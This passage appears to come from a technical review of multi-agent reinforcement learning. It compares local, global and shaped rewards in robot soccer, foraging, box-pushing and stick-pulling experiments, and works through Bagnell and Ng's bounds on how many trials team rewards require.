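The scores before training also suggest why learning converged fastest under shaped reward. The untrained robots delivered three objects in 150 minutes of combined running time, or one every 50 minutes. If untrained simulated robots did about as badly, a robot under local reward would have received its first positive reward after about five trials. Under shaped reward, it would have received one as soon as it picked something up. Early in training, the long chain of steps before a delivery was probably a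 serious obstacle even for robots whose reward depended only on their own actions. Shaped reward eased this temporal credit assignment problem.

### Why the ranking reversed

Balch was not certain why the two tasks gave opposite results, but favoured the explanation that variety is more likely to help when a task needs several robots, as soccer does and foraging does not.

Foraging and soccer differ in how much one robot's choices affect its teammates' rewards. When a soccer robot leaves its goal open, most of the penalty falls on its teammates, whereas a foraging robot that learns to take red objects to the red bin barely reduces its teammates' rewards. A foraging robot that collects more for itself also raises the team's total, but that alone doesn't make local reward work, since goals add up too and local reward still produced a losing soccer team.

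In the Nomad trials, a robot working alone delivered 8.4 objects and a pair delivered 14.6. If the pair shared the work evenly, the second robot earned 7.3 for itself but raised the team's total by only 6.2, because the first robot delivered 1.1 fewer than it had alone. By this rough estimate, the second robot's local reward overstated its value to the team by about 18 percent, though both were positive. The loss may have come from competition for objects, since the pair cleared almost three-quarters of the field, or from the robots getting in each other's way.

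Local reward in foraging was therefore close to an aligned reward, one that rises whenever a robot improves the team's result by changing its own action. It gave the robots a clearer learning signal while only slightly weakening their incentive to help the team. In soccer, however, local reward encouraged robots to play the wrong role.

The number of skills does not explain the reversal. Panait and Luke cite simulated herding experiments by Mitchell Potter and colleagues, which suggest that specialists help when a task requires many different skills, regardless of its difficulty. Yet Balch's foragers had six skills and his soccer players had three, and soccer was the task where specialists helped. A forager can use its skills one after another, while a soccer team needs someone attacking and someone defending at the same time.

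### Which team rewards favour variety

Amir and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, give a more exact account of when varied teams have an advantage. In their model, each of *N* agents divides one unit of effort among *M* tasks, and *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the effort that agent *i* puts into task *j*. A function *T* turns the efforts on a task into a score, and a function *U* combines the scores into the team's reward:

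$$R = U\big(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\ \dots,\ T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big)$$

The gain from variety is the best reward a team can earn when its members may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward it can earn when they must all divide it the same way.

A varied team can outperform a uniform one only if a task's score can rise when fewer agents supply the same total effort. Amir and colleagues prove this by taking any varied team and giving every agent the team's average division of effort. If concentrating effort never raises a score, this change lowers no score, since each task still receives the same total effort, and the team is now uniform.

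If concentrating effort instead always raises the score, letting agents in the best uniform team specialise, while keeping the total effort on each task the same, raises the team's score. The exception is a uniform team that already does best by putting all its effort into one task, because it has no other tasks to divide among its agents.

The table gives the gain for four agents and two tasks when each agent must choose one task. The highest possible reward is 1.

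| How the two scores combine | Every agent must work on the task | Score is the share of agents on the task | One agent is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worse score counts | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The scores average | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The better score counts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If agents can split their effort between tasks, the 0.5 in the middle column falls to 0, because a uniform team can then cover both tasks equally. The 1 in the right-hand column falls to 0.5.

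Balch's foraging task fits the centre of the table if collecting red objects and collecting blue objects are treated as the two tasks. The number of deliveries of each colour is roughly the sum of what the robots bring in, and the team's score is the sum over the two colours. The score doesn't depend on which robot makes each delivery, so variety among the robots doesn't raise it. Each robot can also handle both colours, so a uniform team need not neglect either one. Variety does help when one agent is enough for each task and the task scores are averaged, and attack and defence in soccer are closer to that case.

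The result explains why specialists were useful in one of Balch's tasks and unnecessary in the other, but not why the varied foraging teams did worse. In the model, the gain can never fall below zero, because agents that are free to differ can also behave alike. The model also uses a shared reward throughout, so it cannot show how local reward compares with global reward.

A shortfall can arise when agents have to learn. Amir and colleagues trained eight agents on a game with eight tasks, in which the team scored only if everyone chose the same task. Teams whose members had separate neural networks scored 0.75 less on average than teams that shared one network, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, because they took longer to learn to choose the same task. The gap shrank towards zero with more training.

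Balch's global-reward teams may also have needed more training. But separate learning cannot fully explain why they fell short, because the robots given local rewards also learned separately and did well.

The prediction also depends on what counts as a task. Amir and colleagues analyse level-based foraging, a standard grid-world test in which agents collect food items, and conclude that variety among the agents often helps. If each of eight items needs one agent, eight identical agents all go to the same item and collect one per step, while eight agents that spread out can collect eight. Balch's robots spread out even when their policies are identical, because they start from different places, see different objects and fetch whichever is nearest.

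A small change to the foraging task can make specialists useful. In *Niche Selection for Foraging Tasks in Multi-Robot Teams Using Reinforcement Learning*, Balch and Ulam studied a version in which being a generalist may put a robot at a disadvantage. Their robots learned to divide themselves into specialists and generalists in the proportions that biologists' foraging theory predicts. *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* also reports that varied decision-making is important for getting the best results from real and simulated swarms. Balch's result therefore applies to foraging in which handling both colours brings no disadvantage, not to foraging in general.

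### From two experiments to one sentence

Panait and Luke summarize the soccer and foraging studies as showing that agents learn faster under local reward but do not always achieve better results than under global reward. They add that local reward gave better results in foraging and global reward in soccer, which matches Balch's findings.

The claim about speed fits the two papers less well. In the soccer paper, Balch says that local reward leads to faster learning, citing policy changes as evidence. In the foraging paper, Balch says that shaped reward trained teams faster than delayed rewards, which include both the local reward for deliveries and the global reward. Balch does not say that robots learned faster under plain local reward than under global reward.

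The speed of shaped reward does not clearly support the survey's sentence, because shaped reward differs from global reward in two ways. It is local, meaning that it depends on the robot's own actions, and it also rewards intermediate steps. Plain local reward depends on the robot's own actions too but was slower to settle, so rewarding intermediate steps must account for at least part of the advantage. A global reward that also rewarded pickups and progress towards the bin would have helped to separate the two effects.

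Later in training, however, the shaped teams did no better than those under plain local reward. Shaping also required someone to decide in advance which intermediate steps to reward. Balch generally preferred to reward deliveries alone, because that builds in less of the programmer's bias, but recommended shaped reward when quick learning is essential.

The survey's claim may still be right about foraging, for a reason that Balch does not give. Within 300 trials, local-reward teams reached scores that global-reward teams did not. This is more direct evidence of faster learning than the policy changes in soccer, where the global-reward teams scored higher. Judged by scores, local reward looks faster in the task where it also gave the better result, and Balch's experiments contain no clear case of a team that reached a good score sooner under local reward but ended up worse.

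Based on the two studies, Panait and Luke also advise choosing the reward according to how much specialisation the designer wants, since local reward makes teams more uniform. This would have worked in soccer, but in foraging, a designer who chose global reward to get specialists would have got robots that differed from one another and delivered fewer objects.

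## Other early robot experiments: shared signals and handover tasks

In Balch's foraging task, each robot could find, carry and deliver an object without help. Other early experimenters gave their robots tasks whose benefit comes partly or entirely through a teammate, such as giving way in a crowd, passing an object on or holding a stick until help arrives. These tasks are harder to learn with local reward, because a robot that does the first half of a job may get no reward for it.

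### Matarić's reward for partial progress

Balch took the idea of shaped reward from Maja Matarić, who developed it on physical robots. In *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, Matarić (1994) trained groups of up to four wheeled robots to collect pucks and bring them home. Grasping, dropping and avoiding obstacles were built in, but the robots had to learn when to wander, disperse, go home and rest.

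A robot chose among these using four yes-or-no conditions: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether its internal clock showed night, when it was supposed to rest at home. These conditions produce 16 situations and a table of 64 entries, compared with 3,072 in Balch's foraging experiment.

Part of the shaped reward depends on events. A robot gains reward when it grasps a puck, drops one at home or is at home when night ends. It loses reward when it drops a puck elsewhere or is away from home when night ends. The rest comes from what Matarić calls progress estimators, which give reward while a behaviour is still under way. One is active whenever the robot carries a puck:

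$$R_{\text{home}} = \begin{cases} \text{positive} & \text{if the robot is getting nearer home} \\ \text{negative} & \text{if it is getting farther away} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The other is active whenever another robot is close:

$$R_{\text{space}} = \begin{cases} \text{positive} & \text{if the distance to the other robot has increased} \\ \text{negative} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

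The table entry for behaviour *b* in condition *c* is simply the sum of all the reward the robot has received for using *b* in *c*:

$$A(c,b) = \sum_t R(c,t), \qquad R = R_{\text{events}} + R_{\text{home}} + R_{\text{space}}$$

Unlike Q-learning, this rule has no term that passes value back from later situations, so temporal credit assignment depends entirely on the intermediate rewards.

Progress estimators also reduce the effect of lucky accidents. Suppose a robot with a puck wanders into the home zone while avoiding an obstacle. The delivery reward then goes to the wrong behaviour, and the robot may need many more trials to correct the mistake. If the robot also receives a small reward whenever it moves closer to home, one lucky arrival has less effect on what it learns. Matarić relied on choosing subgoals that did not conflict. Later work on potential-based shaping established when such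 extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

### What the foraging robots learned in fifteen minutes

Matarić compared three schemes in twenty 15-minute trials each, measuring how much of the correct policy the robots had learned by the end. Matarić had worked out that policy by hand and tested it against alternatives.

| Reward given for | Learning rule | Share of the correct policy learned |
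|---|---|---|
| Dropping a puck at home | Q-learning | At most one-third |
| All the events | Summed reward | At least half, about 60 percent on average |
| All the events, plus progress | Summed reward | At least two-thirds |

This is a better test of speed than counting policy changes, because it measures how close each group came to the same target in the same time. But it does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the first two schemes also differ in their learning rule, and the third differs from the second in how the robots explore. In the third scheme, a progress estimator ends any behaviour that makes no progress for a fixed time, and the robot then tries another.

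All three rewards were local, since no robot was rewarded for a teammate's puck. The experiment supports the claim that more frequent reward speeds learning, but it does not compare local with global reward. Balch's simulated robots eventually did as well with a plain local reward for deliveries as with a shaped one, so the robots in the first scheme may mainly have needed more time to learn.

Some entries never settled. When a robot without a puck met another robot, any movement away from it helped, so wandering and going home often worked as well as dispersing, and the ranking of the three kept changing. The same happened when a robot with a puck met another and could either disperse or go home. Near-ties may also explain why Balch's soccer robot alternated between goalkeeper and mid-back, but here Matarić could identify them as the cause.

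Other entries were slow to settle because the robots had too little feedback or practice. Wandering in search of pucks had no progress estimator, so a robot could do the right thing for a long time before receiving any reward. Robots were seldom carrying a puck and avoiding a teammate when night fell, so they had few chances to try all four behaviours in that situation. Even so, the one learned table Matarić prints for the third scheme has the correct first choice in 15 of the 16 situations. In the other, wandering outranks going home by 100 to 95.

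Larger groups learned more slowly under all three schemes, and Q-learning was affected most. Unlike in the coin-flip team, a teammate could delay or prevent a robot's reward by blocking its way home, so local reward did not make learning time independent of team size. The exception was dispersing, which robots learned faster in larger groups because crowding gave them more opportunities to practise it.

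### Two robots and a box

Matarić (1997) used radio communication for tasks that depend more on teammates. In the first, two six-legged robots had to push a long box towards a light. Each robot could sense contact with the box and the direction and rough distance of the light, but not its partner or the box's orientation. Matarić describes the box as too large for either robot to push to the goal alone, whereas Matarić (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, describes a one-robot solution as possible but much less efficient.

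If the box moves closer to the light, either robot may deserve the credit, and one may have been undoing the other's work. To remove this ambiguity, the robots shared their sensor readings and took turns taking control. The robot in control chose an action for itself and one for its partner, and both carried them out. Each robot then calculated the reward from the combined readings, using the same formula as its partner.

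The two rewards were identical apart from noise, so this was a global reward for a team of two. Structural credit assignment was easier than usual because the robot in control had chosen both actions and could link the result to that pair of actions.

Both robots learned the desired policy in over 85 percent of trials, taking 7.3 minutes on average. They specialised, one as a left-pusher and the other as a right-pusher, depending on which end of the box each was at. Matarić introduced the turn-taking to make the learning converge, but gives no figures for robots that did not take turns, so the size of its effect is unknown.

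The method requires much more computation in larger teams. Each robot's table had 625 entries, one for each combination of 25 combined sensor states and 25 pairs of actions. With five actions per robot, a team of five would have to compare 3,125 joint actions in every state, and a team of ten would have to compare almost ten million.

### Learning to give way

In the second task, four wheeled robots that could already collect pucks had to learn two social rules. They had to yield when another robot was in the way and tell others where the pucks were. Neither rule directly benefits the robot that follows it, because yielding delays its own delivery and announcing a pile of pucks attracts competitors. A purely local reward therefore gives a robot little incentive to learn either rule, just as the robots at Panait and Luke's bridge have no incentive to let each other cross first.

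Matarić's social scheme adds two rewards to the one for a robot's own progress:

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{progress}} + w_2 R_{\text{imitation}} + w_3 R_{\text{others}}$$

The imitation term rewards a robot for repeating what another robot has been doing. The last term, vicarious reinforcement, gives the robot part of the reward that other robots receive. The weights set how much each term counts.

In the yielding experiment, each robot broadcast by radio what it was doing and what reward it was receiving, but only to nearby robots. When one robot yielded, the other reached its goal, earned its reward and shared it with the robot that had let it pass. When a robot announced some pucks, the robots that followed the message found them and shared the reward they earned. Robots also learned from the broadcasts which behaviours had just been rewarded, so they could copy those instead of trying everything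 themselves.

Sharing rewards changes a robot's incentive to yield. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1 and the delay from yielding reduces a robot's reward by 0.3. Under local reward, yielding is worth −0.3. If the robot also receives the full reward for a delivery that its yielding made possible, yielding is worth 0.7. The robot still gains from its own deliveries, so it has no reason to yield permanently.

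While two robots are close together, they are in effect a team of two under global reward. Sharing rewards only with neighbours can therefore correct the incentive without adding the noise of the whole team, as long as the robots that a choice affects are the ones within radio range. Matarić argues that the method should scale well because communication stays local, but tested it only with four robots.

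All four robots learned both rules in over 90 percent of trials, in 20 to 25 minutes on average. Matarić also reports that the group collected a fixed number of pucks faster, but gives no times. The experiment shows that robots can learn the rules this way, but without figures for robots that did not share rewards, it does not show how much sharing helped.

Imitation could have caused standoffs, because two robots that have both learned to yield may both stop when they meet. Noise in the robots' sensors and motors broke these standoffs. In simulation, a designer might have to add this randomness deliberately.

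Matarić avoided central control because a controller would need up-to-date information about every robot, and communication would become a bottleneck in a large group. But Matarić programmed in the rules for sharing reward, so the robots did not have to invent them. Cooperation may be harder for agents that must each learn their own shaped rewards. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) concludes from experiments with such agents that effective cooperation requires central coordination.

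### Why discounting underpays the first robot

Yielding can bring a reward within moments, but when robots divide a job into stages, the robot that does the first stage may wait much longer for its reward. Tangamchit, Dolan and Khosla (2002), in *The Necessity of Average Rewards in Cooperative Multirobot Learning*, studied missions made up of subtasks that the robots share. They found that methods based on average reward led robots to divide the work purposefully, while Q-learning and similar methods, which discount later rewards, did not.

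A handover example with invented numbers shows how discounting can have this effect. A fast robot fetches objects, and a slower one stays near the bin. If the fast robot works alone, it makes a delivery every 12 steps. It can instead reach a meeting point after 8 steps and hand the object over. The slower robot then takes 6 steps to deliver it and 2 to return, so it can accept a new object every 8 steps. With handovers, deliveries come at steps 14, 22, 30 and so on, and the team makes 14 in 120 steps, compared with 10 without handovers.

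Suppose both robots receive 1 for every delivery, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. A delivery *t* steps from now is then worth 0.8<sup>*t*</sup>. For the fast robot, the two policies have these values:

$$V_{\text{alone}} = \gamma^{12} + \gamma^{24} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{12}}{1-\gamma^{12}} \approx 0.074$$

$$V_{\text{handover}} = \gamma^{14} + \gamma^{22} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{14}}{1-\gamma^{8}} \approx 0.053$$

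The fast robot's discounted reward is therefore higher when it works alone, even though the team makes four fewer deliveries. At the meeting point, the next delivery is 6 steps away if the robot hands the object over and 4 steps away if it carries the object itself. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, that delivery is worth 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 0.26, with a handover and 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 0.41, without one. The extra deliveries from handing over come too late, and are therefore discounted too heavily, to make up the difference.

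Average-reward learning removes this bias. In the Monte Carlo method that Tangamchit and colleagues used, a robot evaluates its choices at the end of a trial by the reward it collected. If it uses the average over the whole trial, a late delivery counts as much as an early one, so 14 deliveries score higher than 10.

Weaker discounting would also work in this example. With γ at 0.99, handing over is worth 11.2 and working alone 7.8. With γ at 0.9, handing over is still better, but the values are 0.402 and 0.394, a difference that a robot with noisy rewards could easily miss. The word "necessity" in the title is therefore too strong for this handover, though a designer who uses discounting has to choose γ to suit the length of the whole chain.

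Average reward also has a drawback. If every choice in a trial receives the same credit, a robot's other choices add noise to its estimate of any one choice, so it may need more trials to learn which ones mattered.

### Who receives the reward, and when

Discounting determines how much a later delivery is worth to a robot, but only if the robot is rewarded for that delivery, which depends on what Tangamchit and colleagues call reward scope. If only the robot that drops the object in the bin is rewarded, the fast robot gets no reward for handing objects over, whatever the value of γ.

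The table shows what the fast robot in the example would earn by working alone and by handing over.

| | Local reward: only the delivering robot is paid | Global reward: both robots are paid |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | Alone 0.074, handover 0 | Alone 0.074, handover 0.053 |
| Total over 120 steps | Alone 10, handover 0 | Alone 10, handover 14 |

The fast robot cooperates only when the reward is global and its total is undiscounted. An experimenter who tried global reward with heavy discounting might therefore wrongly conclude that global reward does not help.

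Tangamchit and colleagues tested these settings in simulation and then on real robots. In *Crucial Factors Affecting Decentralized Multirobot Learning in an Object Manipulation Task*, Tangamchit, Dolan and Khosla (2003) varied the reward scope, the learning algorithm, and the diversity and number of robots. Either the wrong reward scope or the wrong algorithm could prevent the robots from learning the best cooperative solution, but diversity and number did not have this effect.

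A second set of tests replaced the learning algorithm with another factor, the delay before global information reaches a robot. *Crucial Factors Affecting Cooperative Multirobot Learning* (Tangamchit, Dolan and Khosla, 2003) found that this delay could also prevent cooperation. A longer version under the same title (Tangamchit, Dolan and Khosla, 2004) varied all five factors and confirmed that three could block cooperation: how a robot values future reward, the reward scope and the delay.

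The handover example suggests one way delay could do this. A robot detects its own deliveries immediately but relies on messages to learn of a teammate's. With γ at 0.9, the value of handing over was 0.402, compared with 0.394 for working alone. If news of each delivery by the slower robot arrives one step late, the value of handing over falls to 0.362, below that of working alone. A late message can also arrive after the robot has started another action, which then wrongly gets the credit.

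In the example, local reward gives the fast robot a clean signal, so it would probably learn quickly to carry every object to the bin on its own, and the team would deliver 10 objects instead of 14.

### Pulling sticks in pairs

Local reward can work even when robots depend on each other. Li and colleagues simulated stick-pulling robots that could succeed only in pairs. The robots did about as well under local reward, which went to both partners, as under global reward.

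Two to six robots search an arena with four sticks. A robot that finds a free stick grips it and waits. If another robot arrives in time, the two pull the stick out together. Otherwise, the first robot lets go and resumes its search. Each robot learns only how long to wait. It changes its waiting time slightly, monitors its reward for a while, and either continues in the same direction or undoes the change and tries the opposite one.

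Help rarely arrives in time if robots wait too briefly, but waiting too long can leave four robots each holding a different stick, with none free to help. A team can avoid both problems if some robots wait a long time while others move on quickly.

Li and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of reward and team type. The robots learned for 1,600 simulated minutes, and the researchers then measured how often the robots pulled out a stick over the next 1,600 minutes. The researchers repeated each run 100 times.

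| | All robots share one waiting time | Each robot learns its own waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Local reward | Not tested | Better than teams with one shared waiting time; most teams specialised |
| Global reward | Matched the best shared waiting time with five or six robots, but fell short on average with two to four | No significant difference from local reward |

The missing combination would have been awkward to run. If all the robots must share one waiting time, their separate local rewards may imply different changes to it, and the designer needs a rule for combining them.

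In one run, four robots all started with a waiting time of 210 seconds and split into two groups, one with long waiting times and one with short ones. This matches earlier systematic tests, in which specialisation helped when there were no more robots than sticks. The reward did not directly favour variety. Balch's soccer and foraging teams became more uniform under local reward, but Li and colleagues' result shows that local reward does not always have this effect. The learned waiting times were slightly worse than the best combinations the researchers found by systematic search.

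Li and colleagues attribute the similar results under local and global reward to the close alignment between individual and team performance. Each success adds 1 to the local reward of both partners, whichever of them gripped the stick first, so the local rewards add up to twice the team's total. With two robots, every success involves both, so local and global reward are identical. With six, each robot takes part in a third of the successes on average, but its global reward also includes the other two-thirds, so local reward should give the cleaner signal. The published comparison covers performance after 1,600 minutes of learning, so it cannot show whether the cleaner signal made the robots learn faster.

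Rewarding both partners matters more than whether the reward is called local. If Li and colleagues had rewarded only the second robot, whose arrival completes the pull, holding a stick would bring no reward and would take time away from finding sticks that others were holding. Each robot would do best to let go at once, so no robot would ever find a teammate waiting, and the team would pull out no sticks. The waiting times might quickly settle at zero, and an experimenter who counted policy changes would record fast convergence.

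## Bagnell and Ng: how many trials a team reward needs

The robot teams in these experiments had at most eight members, too few to show how learning time grows with team size. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved that a learner given only the team reward needs, in the worst case, a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of agents. If the learner also receives every agent's local reward, then under certain assumptions the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of team size.

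### Agents on a graph

Bagnell and Ng's main example is a city's traffic lights. Each light is an agent that has a state, such as the length of its queue, and chooses actions, such as when to change colour. Lines on a graph connect agents that directly influence each other. An agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of its neighbours, a group that includes the agent itself. A light can affect a distant one only through the neighbours between them, one link per time step.

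Agent *i* earns a local reward *R<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, which depends on its own state and action. The team reward is the average:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

Because the team reward is an average, a policy can score close to the best even when many agents choose wrongly. In a one-step task where the best policy scores 1, a policy that scores 0.95 can have 5,000 of 100,000 lights choosing wrongly.

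A trial is a run of *T* steps, such as a day of traffic. The sample complexity of a learning method is the number of trials it needs to learn a policy close to the best one.

### Why the team reward reveals so little

The lower bound comes from a one-step task, essentially the same as the coin-flip team's, in which each agent earns 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. The noise argument for that team assumed that each agent learned alone, by averaging. Bagnell and Ng's bound applies to every learner, including a central one that chooses all the agents' actions, remembers every result and has unlimited computing power.

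The proof works by counting the policies the learner could end up with. The number of agents that chose correctly is a whole number from 0 to *n*, so each trial has only *n* + 1 possible team rewards. Suppose first that the learner makes no random choices. Its behavior on each trial and the policy it finally outputs then depend only on the rewards it has received so far. After *m* trials there are at most (*n* + 1)<sup>*m*</sup> possible sequences of rewards, so the learner has at most that many possible outputs.

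Now choose each agent's right action by a coin flip. Any policy fixed in advance will be right for about half the agents, so its expected score *U* is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, gives the chance that the policy scores close to 1:

$$P(U \ge 1 - 2\epsilon) \le e^{-2(0.5 - 2\epsilon)^2 n}$$

The learner does not fix its policy in advance, because it chooses after seeing the rewards. The proof therefore bounds the chance that any of the possible outputs is good. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so

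$$P(\text{some possible output has } U \ge 1-2\epsilon) \le (n+1)^m\, e^{-2(0.5-2\epsilon)^2 n}$$

Bagnell and Ng take ε below 0.05, which makes 2(0.5 − 2ε)<sup>2</sup> greater than 0.32. (One inequality sign in the published proof points the wrong way at this step, but the result is unaffected.) If *m* is small enough, the right-hand side is below 1/4. The learner's expected score over the random tasks is then less than 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (1 − 2ε), or 1 − 1.5ε. There must therefore be at least one task on which it falls short of the best policy by more than ε. The same holds for a learner that makes random choices, because it amounts to a random mixture of learners that don't. Solving for *m* gives the number of trials that every learner needs on some task:

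$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

The logarithms are natural. For 100 agents, the formula gives 6.6, so the learner needs at least 7 trials. For 100,000 agents, it gives about 2,800. For a team of eight, like Balch's largest, it gives less than one trial, so the theorem sets no useful minimum for teams of that size.

Bagnell and Ng write that a learner might need "on the order of" 100,000 days, or 274 years, for 100,000 traffic lights. That figure leaves out the theorem's logarithm and its factor of 0.32, which together reduce it 36-fold. The theorem itself guarantees a wait of nearly eight years.

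The bound also applies to methods that first estimate local rewards from the team reward, as Chang, Ho and Kaelbling do, because all their information comes from that reward. But it is a worst-case result and depends on every agent having its own right action. If the designer knew that the same action was right for every agent, a single trial would reveal which one it was.

### How many trials are enough

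A simple method solves this task in at most *n* + 1 trials. On the first trial, every agent takes its first action. On each later trial, one agent switches and the rest stay as they were. If the number of correct choices rises by 1, that agent should switch, and if it falls by 1, the agent should not.

Switching several agents at once can be quicker. For example, four trials are enough to find the right actions for five agents, A to E. In the first trial, all five take their first action. In the other three, A, B and D switch to their second action, then A, C and D, then B, C and D, while the rest keep their first. From the change in the total between the first trial and each later one, we can work out how many of the three switchers now have the right action. A, B and C each appear in two of the groups and D in all three, so the sum of the three counts is odd exactly when D's second action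 is right. Once we know D's right action, simple arithmetic gives those of A, B and C, and the first trial's total then gives E's.

The task is equivalent to a well-studied puzzle about finding counterfeit coins with a spring scale, where each weighing reveals only how many coins in a group are fake. Martinsson (2022) explains in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* that finding every fake among *n* coins takes at least *n*/log<sub>2</sub>(*n* + 1) weighings. This is again a counting argument, since a result with *n* + 1 possible values can answer at most log<sub>2</sub>(*n* + 1) yes-or-no questions. The best known schemes need about 2*n*/log<sub>2</sub> *n* weighings when *n* is large, and the factor-of-2 gap remains open. Two-colour Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden row of pegs and learns only how many are right, is essentially the same puzzle.

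| Trials without noise | 100 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bagnell and Ng's lower bound for a near-best policy | 7 | 2,800 |
| Lower bound for finding every right action | 16 | 6,021 |
| Best known schemes (approximate formula) | 30 | 12,000 |
| Switching one agent at a time | 101 | 100,001 |
| Each agent averaging on its own, with some errors | 400 | 400,000 |

Bagnell and Ng's bound therefore grows at about the right rate for this task, though the number of trials actually needed grows somewhat more slowly than *n*. But the efficient schemes need a central learner that decides which agents switch and combines the results. Independent learners don't know what their teammates did, so they need something like the number of trials in the last row.

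### Learning from every agent's reward

If the learner can see all the local rewards, it can solve the same task in one trial. Every agent takes its first action, and those that receive a reward of 0 switch actions.

Bagnell and Ng's second theorem covers the general case, with many states, several steps and chance events. The learner first explores for *m* trials and records what happens to each agent. From these records, it estimates how each agent's state changes and what rewards the agent earns. It then computes the policy that maximises the team's average reward in this estimated model. The number of trials that suffices is

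$$m = O\big(\log n \cdot \text{poly}(\dots)\big)$$

The polynomial depends on the desired accuracy, the numbers of states and actions, the length of a trial and the size of the neighbourhoods, but not on *n*.

The logarithm comes from requiring all the estimates to be accurate at once. Suppose an agent's right action earns 1 with probability 0.8 and its wrong action with probability 0.2. If the agent tries one action *c* times and judges it by whether the average is above 0.5, its chance of error is at most *e*<sup>−0.18*c*</sup> by Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that at least one of *n* agents is wrong is at most *n* times this bound. To keep that chance below 5 percent, 43 trials are enough for 100 agents and 81 for 100,000. If the team can tolerate a small share of wrong agents, the number of trials doesn't need to grow with *n*, because each agent's chance of error depends only on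 *c*.

The second part of the proof shows that small errors in many local estimates do not add up to a large error for the team. A change in one agent's state can affect only the agents within *T* steps of it on the graph. If at most *r*(*T*) agents are that close, the change alters the team's average result by at most *r*(*T*)*T*/*n*. An error about one agent therefore affects the team's result in proportion to 1/*n*, and summing the errors over *n* agents cancels that factor.

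The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The learner knows which agents are neighbours.
- No agent has more than *B* neighbours, counting itself. Influence then spreads to at most *B<sup>T</sup>* agents during a trial, however large the team is. On a street grid it spreads to far fewer, roughly in proportion to *T*<sup>2</sup>.
- The learner has an exploration policy that tries every action in every combination of neighbouring states often enough.
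- It can find the best policy for the estimated model.

The third assumption can require many trials. Suppose each light on a grid has ten equally likely starting states and two actions. A light and its four neighbours then have 100,000 combinations of states, and random exploration is guaranteed to produce a given combination and action only once in 200,000 trials on average. The lights would pass through many combinations within a day-long trial, so the real requirement should be much lower. But log *n* leaves out a factor that could outweigh the reduction in trials for any realistic city.

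The fourth assumption lets the analysis ignore how much computation is needed. A hundred agents with two states each have 2<sup>100</sup> joint states, far too many to list. Bagnell and Ng acknowledge that the computation is heavy but prefer it to gathering a huge amount of real-world experience. They also point to approximate planners that exploit local structure.

### Two tests

Bagnell and Ng tested the prediction on the noisy two-action task, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. They report 400 agents in the text but 200 in the figure. One learner saw only the team reward and estimated each agent's rewards by least squares, which finds the estimates that best fit all the totals. A second learner estimated them from the local rewards and learned faster. A gradient-based method that used the team reward did significantly worse than either.

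They also measured how the number of trials needed grew with team size. The text defines success as reaching a quarter of the optimal reward, which must be a slip. The best policy earns 0.8 per agent on average, and a team in which every agent chose wrongly would still earn a quarter of that, 0.2. The figure's caption refers to near-optimal reward, which makes more sense.

A rough calculation gives the expected gap in trials between local and team reward. An agent's choice moves its expected reward 0.3 above or below 0.5, and the reward has a variance of 0.16. After *m* trials with random actions, the estimate of that effect has a variance of about 0.16/*m* under local reward. Under team reward, the variance is about 0.16*n*/(*m* − *n*), because the total includes the noise of all *n* agents and the learner has to fit *n* unknowns. For the effect to be two standard errors from zero, the learner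 needs about 8 trials under local reward and about 8*n* under team reward, which is roughly 1,600 team-reward trials for 200 agents and 3,200 for 400.

Noise therefore makes the team reward even less efficient than the 2005 lower bound suggests. *Phase Transitions in the Pooled Data Problem* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2017) analyses a closely related problem, in which a researcher has to label *n* items using tests that each give counts for a group of items. Without noise, the number of tests needed grows as *n*/log *n*. If the noise stays in constant proportion to the variation in the counts, the number grows at least as fast as *n* log *n*. This result does not transfer exactly, because it requires every label to be correct and every test to be planned in advance. But it suggests that for noisy traffic, Bagnell and Ng's loose figure of 100,000 days may be more realistic than the 2,800 that their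 theorem guarantees.

The second test used a simulated ring of computers that fail at random, and fail more often when a neighbour is down. Each agent decides when to reboot its machine, and the aim is to keep as many machines running as possible. Bagnell and Ng trained the agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, using either the team reward or only the rewards from each agent's own neighbourhood. The agents learned much faster with local rewards. They needed about the same number of trials at every size tested, up to more than 100 agents, while with the team reward the number of trials grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

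### Observing local rewards and maximising them

The second theorem's learner observes local rewards but chooses the policy that is best for the team. In the ring of computers, each agent instead adjusted its policy to increase its own neighbourhood's reward, and Bagnell and Ng note that this version "is not guaranteed to converge to the globally optimal (cooperative) solution". It probably worked because local and team incentives happened to agree, since an agent that keeps its own machine running also protects its neighbours.

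Traffic lights can easily have conflicting incentives. Suppose light A gets a reward of 1 if it releases its whole queue and 0.8 if it holds some cars back. Releasing them all jams the next light, B, and cuts its reward from 1 to 0.5. An agent that maximises A's reward releases the whole queue, for a combined reward of 1.5. A planner that has seen both lights' rewards holds some cars back, for a combined reward of 1.8. The agent and the planner have the same clean information about A and learn its rewards equally fast.

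| | Each agent maximises its own reward | The learner maximises the team reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Observes only the team reward** | Not possible without first estimating the local rewards | Trials grow at least as fast as *n*/log *n* in the worst case |
| **Observes local rewards** | Often fast, but the policy may harm the team | Trials grow as log *n*, given the four assumptions |

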